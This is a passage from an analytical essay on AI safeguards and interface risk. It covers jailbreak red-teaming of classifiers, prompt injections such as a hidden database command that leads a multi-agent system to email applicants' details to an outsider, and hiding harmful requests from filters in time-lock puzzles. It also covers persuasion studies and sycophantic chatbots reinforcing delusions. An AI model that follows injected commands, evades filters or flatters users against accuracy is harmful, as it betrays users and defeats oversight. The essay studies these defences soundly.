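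Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, and they took 30 hours to find its one high-risk flaw. For the system with separate classifiers, they found four jailbreaks that got answers to all the questions, in an average of 27 hours each. They needed 100 hours to find the only such jailbreak for the exchange classifier. These hours depend partly on the attackers' own reports and on who took part. The paid attackers found no universal jailbreak for the two-classifier system either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

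Getting past a filter can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the disguises to Claude Opus 4 and gave it difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. Someone who needs every step of a long procedure to be right would therefore gain less from these jailbreaks than their success rate suggests. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers can probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

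Filters of this kind work best when harmful text looks different from ordinary text, but a prompt injection may look ordinary. "Forward the invoice to this address" is a normal request in an email, and whether it is harmful depends on who wrote it and whose address it is. A classifier trained to recognise weapons instructions is not designed to catch it.

### Keeping outsiders' text away from the plan

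If a model may always confuse data with instructions, one solution is to never show the data to the model that chooses the actions. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system called CaMeL on this principle in 2025, using an earlier idea by the programmer Simon Willison. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works and gives a simple example plan for a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's email address in a group chat and send him the message "Meeting at 3pm".

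1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the chat. It writes a short program that fetches the chat, extracts Bob's address and sends him the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the chat.
3. The interpreter gives the chat to a second model, which has no tools. This model can only return an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with a label that records where it came from and who may read it. The planning model never sees it.
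5. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the label against the operator's rules and either allows the action or blocks it.

Suppose someone in the chat writes that AI assistants should send him the user's password file. Even if this message completely fools the second model, the system won't send the file, because the program has no step that does so. Computer scientists call this property control-flow integrity. It holds for any text in the chat, including attacks nobody has invented yet, as long as the interpreter works correctly.

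An attacker could still write that Bob has a new address and give the attacker's own. The plan would stay the same, but the message would go to the wrong person. The labels exist to stop this kind of attack. An operator could forbid messages to any address from an untrusted source, but this would also block the legitimate request, since the user wanted the assistant to get the address from the chat. The software could instead ask the user to confirm the address.

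CaMeL in effect puts a narrow interface inside a system with an open one. The second model can read anything, but its output has to fit a format the planning model set beforehand. As with the oracles, this restriction makes the system less useful. The planning model has to write the whole program before it receives any results, so it has to predict what they will look like.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average drop was 13.4 points. This suggests that the drop will shrink as models get better at planning, although five models is a small sample.

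They also found a gap in the guarantee. Their example has three agents, all using CaMeL. A coordinating agent gets information about job applicants from a database agent and asks a third agent to send a summary to a colleague. Someone has hidden a command in the database, and the coordinating agent copies it into the summary without its planning model reading it. But the summary becomes part of the request to the third agent, whose planning model treats that request as coming from its user. That model follows the hidden command and adds a step that emails the applicants' details to an outsider.

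The remedy is to apply the same separation between agents. One agent sends another its instructions in one channel and any outside data in a second channel that the receiving planner can't read. In tests with 949 attacks on each of the five models, the average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and zero with the two channels. The extra separation lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average in the 112 professional tasks. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without either defense, so the attacks were probably not the hardest it could face.

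A system that operates a computer by looking at the screen is harder to protect, because what it should do next depends on what appears. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote a program with a branch for each situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice on a website. These programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for ordinary office tasks. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a standard test of computer use. An advertisement could still imitate a cookie notice and get the agent to click on it. Control-flow integrity didn't prevent this, because the click was already in the plan.

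CaMeL is one of a growing number of defences that enforce rules outside the model. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, note that several of these defences nearly eliminated attacks in AgentDojo. None can easily handle a request to follow the installation steps on a web page, because there the untrusted text is supposed to determine the actions. Tallam and Miller (2025), writing for a security company in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, add that CaMeL trusts the user's request and doesn't check the text that people read at the end. It therefore doesn't protect against a user who asks for a poison recipe or against a false claim in a summary.

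### What theory says about filters

An attacker may be able to assemble something forbidden from answers that a filter permits. Someone planning a fraud could ask for a polite letter from a bank about a security update, then for a web form that accepts card numbers, then for advice on sending newsletters. Each request has honest uses, and a filter that blocked them all would hinder banks and shops. In 2023 Glukhov and colleagues argued that no filter that judges each answer separately can prevent attackers from combining permitted answers in this way.

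The argument assumes that the attacker knows how to divide the task and put the answers back together. A skilled chemist may be able to do this, but a beginner who needs the model to tell him the steps may not. It also assumes that nobody connects the requests. A developer who looks at an account's whole history is more likely to notice the pattern, although an attacker can spread the requests over several accounts or services.

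*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a different limit on filters that use much less computation than the model they guard. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In a standard puzzle, the solver must find the remainder when x raised to the power 2ᵗ is divided by N, the product of two large secret primes. The obvious method is to start with x and, t times in a row, square the current number and take the remainder. Cryptographers believe there is no substantially faster method for someone who doesn't know the primes, even with many computers working at once. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can use a shortcut.

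An attacker can lock a harmful request inside such a puzzle. Suppose the model can do ten seconds of computation on each prompt, the filter can do a tenth of a second, and the puzzle takes one second to solve. Only the model can then recover the request. The filter can't reject every prompt that contains a puzzle, because the attacker hides the puzzle in the choice of words. A program that writes innocent prompts uses random numbers to help choose its words, and the attacker replaces those numbers with the digits of the puzzle. The result looks like any other innocent prompt.

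The theorem states that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model that an attacker can exploit in this way. That model has to recover the puzzle from the words, solve it and obey the result. No ordinary chatbot is known to do this. Ball and colleagues admit that their model is contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before, as in 2016, when thieves used an apparently theoretical flaw in Ethereum contracts to steal over $60 million.

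The scattered questions that defeated Anthropic's input classifier are a mild version of the same problem, since the model reassembled them and the filter didn't. But the model often wrote out the reassembled question in its reply, where an exchange classifier could read it. The final system also includes a probe that reads the model's hidden states, so it falls outside the theorem, which covers only filters without access to the model's internals. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from external filters alone, which is a good reason to use such probes.

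They prove a similar theorem for filters on replies, and it holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The theorem assumes a standard of harm that no efficient filter can apply, such as one that depends on the distant effects of a complicated business plan. They accept that a filter is easy to build when harmful replies are easy to recognize, so the theorem matters more for subtle advice than for a plain poison recipe.

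### Illusory or imperfect?

These safeguards are better described as imperfect than illusory. CaMeL is a counterexample to the strongest version of the claim that they are illusory, because it lets an operator know in advance that no email, whatever its contents, will add a step to an agent's plan. This assurance covers only that kind of failure.

The other safeguards can still be useful despite the theoretical results. Rice's theorem, Wolf and colleagues' proof that a harmful prompt exists, and the theorems about filters all concern the worst case. They don't determine how often attackers will find that case or how much work finding it will take, and better safeguards have changed both.

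A low failure rate offers little protection when attackers can make many attempts. If an attacker sends the same malicious email once to each of a million assistants and it works on 0.2% of them, the attack succeeds 2,000 times. Operators can limit attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, blocking an account after ten failures cuts the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once from 63% over 100 attempts to just under 10%, but an attacker with ten accounts can still make 100 attempts and is back at 63%.

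The acceptable rate of successful attacks depends on how much harm each one can do. Two thousand emptied bank accounts would be a disaster, while the same number of misleading summaries would be a nuisance, so an assistant that can make payments needs firm rules outside the model as well as good training. The developer has only training and filters to keep a dangerous recipe out of a reply, and a jailbreak that took one person 30 hours to find may work for everyone he shares it with until the developer blocks it.

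## Does conversation influence people more than other text does?

A persuasive reply is harder to filter than a recipe for a poison, because it may contain nothing forbidden. The other half of the claim about direct access is that talking with a system influences people's thinking in a way that other text can't. Researchers can test this by comparing the effects of a conversation with a model and a text by the same model that people only read.

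### A chat against a single message

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared conversation with written messages in experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. Some participants instead read a 200-word message that GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 had written to persuade them.

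The conversations changed opinions more than the messages did, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o (41% more) and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5 (52% more). These figures imply that a short message moved people by about 7 points and a conversation by about 10, so the message had roughly two-thirds of the effect. A month later, 36–42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

But people who had a conversation also read more. Seven replies can contain far more argument than one 200-word message, so the experiment can't show whether the back-and-forth or the amount of text made the difference.

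Several other experiments found no clear advantage for conversation. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on what schools teach. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view through a generic message, a message tailored to the person, a six-turn conversation with direct arguments, or a six-turn "motivational interview", which draws out people's own reasons for changing instead of supplying new ones. The core arguments were much the same in every version. Nearly all the versions changed opinions, typically by 2.5 to 4 points, and the conversations were not clearly more persuasive than the generic message.

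These results conflict less than they seem to. If a message moves opinion by 3 points, a conversation that is 41–52% more persuasive adds only 1.2 to 1.6 points. The smallest difference Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect was about 1.5 to 2 points, so they could easily have missed an advantage of that size.

Two medical trials fit less well with the idea that conversation generally influences people more than other text does. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) reports one of them, which included 915 Americans who had never been screened for bowel cancer. They read a short story, a leaflet by experts or a message from GPT-4.1, or chatted with GPT-4.1. Compared with the story, the chat raised their intention to take a stool test by 13.8 points out of 100, the AI message by 12.9 and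 the leaflet by 7.5. The chat took about three minutes longer than the message.

The chat and the message differed by 0.9 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −3.1 to 4.8. A 41% advantage would have been about 5.3 points, just outside that range. A smaller advantage remains possible, and Sehgal and colleagues don't claim that the two formats are equally effective.

The other trial, *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), involved 1,297 parents whose children had not, as far as they knew, been vaccinated against human papillomavirus, which can cause cancer. Reading official health information for at least three minutes raised parents' intention to vaccinate slightly more than chatting with GPT-4o did. After 45 days, the official information still had a modest effect, but the chats had no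 detectable effect. The trial compared a chatbot with material carefully prepared by human experts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the interface, but it does show that a conversation is not necessarily more persuasive than good written information.

Results from smaller studies are mixed. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025), 200 Hebrew speakers either discussed five policy questions on the messaging app Telegram or read paragraphs about them. People changed 19.2% of their answers after talking to a GPT-4 bot and 18.4% after reading model-written paragraphs. Each condition had only 50 people, and these figures count any change of answer, including changes away from the bot's view.

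*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) controlled the content more strictly by putting the same five facts about recycling or public transport into an essay, a chat and a game. Of the people who chatted, 79% said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% of those who read the essay. But 29% of each group said they were more likely to act. Each group had 14 people, so the difference in importance is between 11 people and 4, which is weak evidence of an effect that might be large.

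*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, also lists mixed results, including a study of environmental campaigning in which neither chatbots nor static statements significantly changed how people said they behaved. Overall, conversation seems to persuade more than a short message in some settings, but even the largest gains are differences of degree.

### The same model at human speed

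*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of the interface. It compared AI models with people in 18,978 text conversations, without telling participants whether they were talking to a person or a model. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinions on British policy, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

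| Persuader | Preparation | Change in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional fundraisers | Received the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Two more four-hour sessions | 9.7 |
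| AI limited to human length and speed | – | about 9.7 |
| AI without these limits | – | about 13 to 14 |

The debaters had helped choose the issues and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and reread their old conversations to see what it would have said in their place. They improved slightly, but the change could have been due to chance.

In these comparisons, the models persuaded better in chat than the people did. Because both sides used chat, the results don't show that it is more persuasive than other interfaces. Chat may have put the fundraisers at a disadvantage, since they were typing to strangers instead of meeting them.

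The condition that limited the AI's speed and length is more informative. Without those limits, the models replied almost immediately with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore made the models wait about 92 seconds and write about 55 words. The conversations had almost the same number of exchanges as before, but the models were no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters.

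This experiment is close to a fair test, which would hold capability and access fixed and change only the interface. The same models argued about the same issues with the same kind of participants, and higher bandwidth added about 4 points. Bandwidth in the literal sense therefore matters here, but with diminishing returns, since the limited models kept about 70% of their effect with less than a fifth of the words per reply. The experiment changed reply length and delay together, so it can't separate their effects.

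Hackenburg and colleagues also measured real donations. Participants talked about the charity Save the Children with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. Claude's lead is clear, but the ratio of about three to one is less certain because the fundraisers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Giving a few pence from a bonus is also much easier than agreeing to a monthly payment.

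The effects mostly faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months after a political conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither Claude nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Argument or rapport?

Whether "direct access" is a fair description depends on how a model persuades people. If it persuades them by supplying more relevant facts, a conversation works much like a long, well-argued article. Persuading them by making them feel understood or flattered relies less on their judgement of the arguments.

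Most of the evidence on political opinions supports the first explanation. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models different instructions and counted the checkable claims they made, such as a figure for hospital waiting times. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to listen to people's views first, or to appeal to their moral values, were less persuasive than those told only to persuade. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

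Limiting the speed and length of the models' replies in 2026 cut the average number of claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. People's ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well the partner understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 to 7 points. The limited models seemed more human than the unlimited ones but were less persuasive, so the models' advantage probably didn't come mainly from seeming human.

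Other results fit this explanation. Argyle and colleagues found that motivational interviewing, which adds no new arguments, was often the least effective method. In the vaccination trial, a chatbot that wrote short, informal replies did worse than one that wrote at its usual length, although both ran on GPT-4o.

The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasion across 13 groups in the 2026 experiments. It may not have caused that variation, because groups that received more claims also differed in other ways, including how much text they read. Nobody randomly assigned some participants to a conversation with 37 claims and others to an article with the same 37. That experiment would be the best way to find out whether conversation adds anything beyond its content.

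A persuader can also supply more claims without supplying better reasons. A conversation with 37 claims in 14 minutes averages one every 23 seconds, which leaves little time to check any of them. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and whether people thought the persuader had made things up. False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones.

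The most persuasive instructions also tended to make models less accurate. In 2025, 62% of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. But inaccuracy doesn't seem to make models more persuasive. When researchers told a version of Llama 3.1 to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, and readers fail to notice them.

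So the models persuade mostly through argument, but they can present more arguments than a reader is able to judge. A long article full of doubtful statistics can do the same. A chatbot makes the problem worse because it can produce that volume instantly and direct it at whatever objection the reader has just raised.

This explanation for changes in opinion may not apply to actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that a conversation's effect on attitudes was uncorrelated with its effect on behaviour, such as signing a petition. Instructing the AI to give information about the issue increased its effect on attitudes but not on behaviour. In the charity experiment, Claude gave a different kind of information, about what each donation would achieve, and people rated it as more empathetic than the fundraisers. That perceived empathy might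 have led people to donate, or people who had already decided to give might have rated their conversation partner more generously on everything.

### How much does it help to know the person?

Conversation could also influence people more because the model learns about the person and adapts. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with 900 people in short online debates (*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 2025). Each participant argued for an assigned side against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents were given the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

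With this information, GPT-4's odds of moving participants towards its side were 81% higher than those of a human opponent without it. That means GPT-4 did better in 64% of the pairs where one persuader outperformed the other. Without the information, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than a person's, a difference that could easily be chance. People did no better with the information than without it.

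GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage and wrote less than the human debaters, so it can't have won by writing more. The result is therefore the best evidence here for an effect that depends on the individual reader.

Larger studies have found smaller effects from personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that, across several methods, personalisation added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no significant difference between tailored and generic messages from GPT-4, and neither did Argyle and colleagues. The 81% estimate from Salvi and colleagues is much less precise, with a range of 26% to 161%, because they had about 150 debates in each of their main conditions.

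All these experiments used fairly basic information, such as age, party and opinions on the issue. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that hard-to-obtain information might matter more. Someone who has talked to the same chatbot every evening for a year may have told it about his debts, his marriage and his fears, and these results don't settle how persuasive a chatbot could become with such a person.

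### When the chatbot agrees too much

The persuasion experiments test whether a model can move people towards a view that someone else chose. A chatbot can also strengthen a view the user already has. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Developers can cause it by accident when they train models on users' ratings, because people often like replies that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback.

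Suppose a man believes that a radio presenter is sending him coded messages. He can't discuss tomorrow's broadcast with a book, and a friend would probably express doubt. A sycophantic chatbot might help him decode the broadcast at any hour, for as long as he likes. Its earlier agreement also stays in the context window, where it can make further agreement more likely. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

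This fits "direct access" better than political persuasion does, because the harm comes from the exchange itself. A static text can contain a widely shared delusion, but it can't adopt one reader's private delusion and develop it with them.

How often this happens is much less clear. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations that included explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company reported 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

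These numbers are large, but they don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 person in 300 has schizophrenia, nearly five times the 0.07% in OpenAI's estimate. With so many users, some would show signs of psychosis every week even if the chatbot had no effect on them. The figures also don't separate people whose delusions grew during the conversation from people who were already ill and got sensible advice.

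These figures also come from the company's own detection methods, and small errors matter when the signs are so rare. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.05% of healthy users, those errors would make up most of the 0.07%. It could also miss people who hide their symptoms or whose delusions sound plausible.

Experiments on ordinary users can also leave cause and effect unclear. In a four-week trial in 2025, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI assigned 981 people to text or voice chatbots and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbots more also reported more loneliness and emotional dependence. But participants chose how much to use them, and lonely people may have chosen to talk more. Researchers can't ethically assign people at risk of psychosis to months with a flattering chatbot. A developer could learn more by releasing a less agreeable model to randomly chosen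 users first and comparing their outcomes with those of users still on the old model.

The harm to vulnerable people is therefore plausible and depends on conversation, but nobody has reliably estimated how much of it chatbots cause.

### Can't people just stop talking?

However persuasive a chatbot is, it has little effect on people who won't talk to it, and people can end a conversation whenever they like. In the vaccination trial, 33 to 39 parents in each chatbot group began that part of the study but left without giving a final answer, compared with 9 in the group that read official information. The political experiments paid people to take part, and in both studies Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would hold such long, demanding conversations outside a survey.

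On the other hand, participants in the 2025 experiments stayed for seven exchanges on average, though they could have left after two and still been paid. Some people might also enjoy arguing with a chatbot more than reading a pamphlet.

The reply is strongest when people know what they are choosing. Participants in the 2026 experiments didn't know whether their partner was a person or a model, and political campaigns reportedly already use AI to exchange text messages with voters. Even someone who knows he is talking to a chatbot may not know that its operator has told it to favour a particular pension or party, and if he doesn't, he hasn't agreed to hear a one-sided argument.

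A manic episode may take away a person's ability to stop talking to a chatbot, which is one reason some governments have begun to regulate companion chatbots. People who do choose to talk to a chatbot often do so again. A single political conversation lost about 85% of its effect within months, but none of these experiments measured the effect of discussing the same subject with the same chatbot every day.

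## What supports the view that no kind of interface is specially dangerous?

People who think that no kind of interface is especially dangerous rely on two kinds of evidence. First, some systems with narrow interfaces have done great damage or could do so. Conversation lets chatbots persuade and flatter people, but a system can do serious harm without it. Second, copies of the same language model pose very different risks when they have different access.

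### A molecule generator and an order router

In 2021 a Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons held a conference on new technology and arms control. It asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, to speak about how people might misuse drug-discovery software. The company had a program that proposes new molecules and normally scores them higher for predicted medical effect and lower for predicted toxicity. For the conference, the company's researchers changed the scoring so that predicted toxicity raised the score.

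Ekins's *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reproduces part of the account that he, Fabio Urbina and two others published in 2022. In less than six hours, their program generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. These included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, and the program predicted that many of the new molecules would be more toxic.

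The program has a narrow interface, since its output is always a molecule. Redirecting it didn't require arguing with it or hiding an instruction in a document. But the toxicity was only a prediction. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computational drug design, points out that nobody made or tested any of these molecules. The experiment therefore showed how easily people can redirect such a program, but it didn't show how dangerous the program's proposals are.

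Chris von Csefalvay, who writes about computational chemistry, agrees in *A different shade of grey* (2022) that anyone in the field could have done the same, but rates the threat as very low. This is because a molecule that scores well on a computer may be impossible to produce at a reasonable cost, and a lack of new designs isn't what holds back people who want chemical weapons. In *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (2022), Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues describe the experiment as a wake-up call but consider existing weapons the easier route. Cédric Invernizzi co-wrote both this paper and the earlier one with Urbina and Ekins.

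The molecule generator is therefore an example of possible harm, though perhaps not very likely harm. It does show that a narrow interface doesn't protect against the people who control a program. The researchers changed the generator's internal scoring, which an ordinary user of a finished product couldn't do.

The trading firm Knight Capital is an example of actual harm. It used a router, a program that sends customers' share orders to the market. The router was ordinary software, not AI, and its outputs were orders to buy or sell shares. The SEC (2013), the American financial regulator, traced what went wrong:

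1. In 2005 Knight moved a piece of the router's code, which broke a function that the firm no longer meant to use. Knight left the function in place.
2. In late July 2012 Knight made a mistake when it installed new code in the router. Certain orders now triggered the broken function, and the router could no longer recognise when it had filled an order.
3. On 1 August, before the market opened, another system sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned an error in the router. Nobody acted on them.
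4. In the first 45 minutes of trading, the router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212.

A trading fault at Knight Capital sent out about 1,500 orders a second. The firm lost more than $460 million, or about $170,000 for every second the fault lasted. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

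The router did this damage because it had direct access to the market, not because of any language ability or intelligence. The same faulty code would have cost Knight nothing in a test environment.

But the case also shows that a narrow output, though it can be as destructive as an open one, is easier to limit. The SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate check that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. Such a check is easy to write because orders have a fixed format and a computer can count them. There is no comparably simple check for whether an essay or an email will do harm.

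### Who can act, and how much harm they can do

The biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink compared the dangers of open and narrow systems in biology. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguishes language models from biological design tools, which learn from biological data and help scientists design proteins or other biological agents. Design tools typically have narrow interfaces, since they return a structure or a sequence. He expects language models mainly to increase the number of people who can cause harm, and design tools mainly to increase the harm that experts can cause:

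| | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Without design tools** | A few people can cause large-scale harm | More people can cause the same harm |
| **With design tools** | A few people can cause greater harm | More people can cause that greater harm |

A language model could help a beginner in ways that a search engine doesn't. It can combine information from many sources, explain it at their level and mention problems they didn't know to ask about. Sandbrink gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s. One suggested reason for its failure is that its chief scientist, a trained virologist, misunderstood something basic about the material he was working with, a mistake that a chatbot might have corrected.

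Some laboratory skills are harder to learn from text. Researchers use the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that people can't easily write down or that nobody has written down. Sandbrink thought language models would help little with physical skills such as handling a pipette, but more with undocumented adjustments to a procedure and with problems that need knowledge from several specialities.

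Design tools could let experts create pathogens worse than any in nature. They could also make biological weapons more predictable, and so more attractive to governments. Such tools are spreading quickly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. That count includes tools for many harmless purposes.

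The two effects could multiply. If language models enabled ten times as many people to carry out an attack, and design tools made each attack ten times as harmful, the expected harm would rise a hundredfold, as long as the newly able people were as likely to attack as the others. These figures are invented, and Sandbrink called most of these risks speculative at the time.

His distinction supports the reply in one respect, because he attributes the worst possible outcomes to tools with narrow interfaces. The safeguard he considers especially effective, requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, also supports it. Screening restricts access to materials, so it can work whether a customer got the design from a chatbot, a design tool or a textbook, although he expects it will need to improve as design tools advance. His claim about beginners, however, depends on what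 a conversation can do for them, and researchers have tested that claim.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. They switched off the models' safety classifiers so that these wouldn't block any answers.

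The participants had five tasks, including measuring small volumes of liquid accurately. Three formed a core sequence of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The researchers gave the participants goals but no instructions, so the participants had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones.

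Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five people without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the true effect could be anything from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6, so the result doesn't show that the models made people less likely to succeed.

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed, about 19% without language models and 40% with them. Because so few did, the trial would probably have missed a fairly large effect. At the rates they found, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

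Other results suggest that the models helped a little. Among people who had them, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of those who didn't, though this difference could be due to chance. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with language models was ahead at 21 of them. They also combined the results for all five tasks and estimated that a language model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They made this estimate after seeing that success was rarer than they had planned for, so it is weaker evidence than a result they had set out to test.

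Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because a video can show what a technique looks like. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells. They had particular trouble with the DNA task because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. An open interface let these novices ask any question, but the models' answers were not always good enough.

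That is also why the result may not apply to the models of 2026. A better model could give the right sequences through the same chat window. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology already make fewer of these errors, and that people are getting better at using language models. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate or using it to predict what happens when models have additional tools.

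The trial also leaves out some of what an attacker would need. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory, equipment and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. Sandbrink suggested that AI might lead more people to attempt such work by making it seem achievable. The trial can't measure that effect because its participants had already agreed to attempt the tasks and were paid by the hour.

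So the trial supports Sandbrink's first claim only weakly, and it tested models that developers have since replaced. It fits the reply fairly well, because the novices' success depended on their own skill and the models' capability, and an open interface didn't make up for a lack of either.

### Safety outside the model

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more general case for this view in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it.

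Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to look at a document. The harm is in the document, which the model isn't given. A model that refused to write any email that might be phishing would have to refuse all requests to write emails. They therefore recommend defences at the point of attack, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work equally well against emails that people write.

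They apply the same reasoning to disinformation. Someone can ask a model for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context himself. They also apply it to biology, because most questions a bioterrorist would ask are about general laboratory work rather than weapons.

The essay makes an exception for sexual images of children. These are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse to make them. The essay is mainly about misuse, and it says the argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection.

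*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts many of these points but argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system. This view is more accurate. For example, training has changed models so that prompt injections are much less likely to succeed. Developers also can't rely on email scanners alone, because some harmful text needs no link or attachment.

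Narayanan and Kapoor also propose judging a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people can already do without it. Hong and colleagues made this kind of comparison by giving both groups internet access. Marginal risk can differ from one harm to another. In 2024 Narayanan, Kapoor and their collaborators judged that openly released models added little risk when used to detect software flaws automatically, but substantial risk when used to create sexual images of people without their consent. The judgment about software flaws was based on the models of that time, so it may no longer hold.

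The examples offered for this view support it less clearly than they seem to. A model lacks context about its users' purposes mainly because it accepts requests for so many purposes. A chess program also has no information about why its user wants to win, but no one can turn a chess move into a phishing email. Context therefore matters more for systems with open interfaces, which is part of what opponents of this view claim.

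### Power and intelligence

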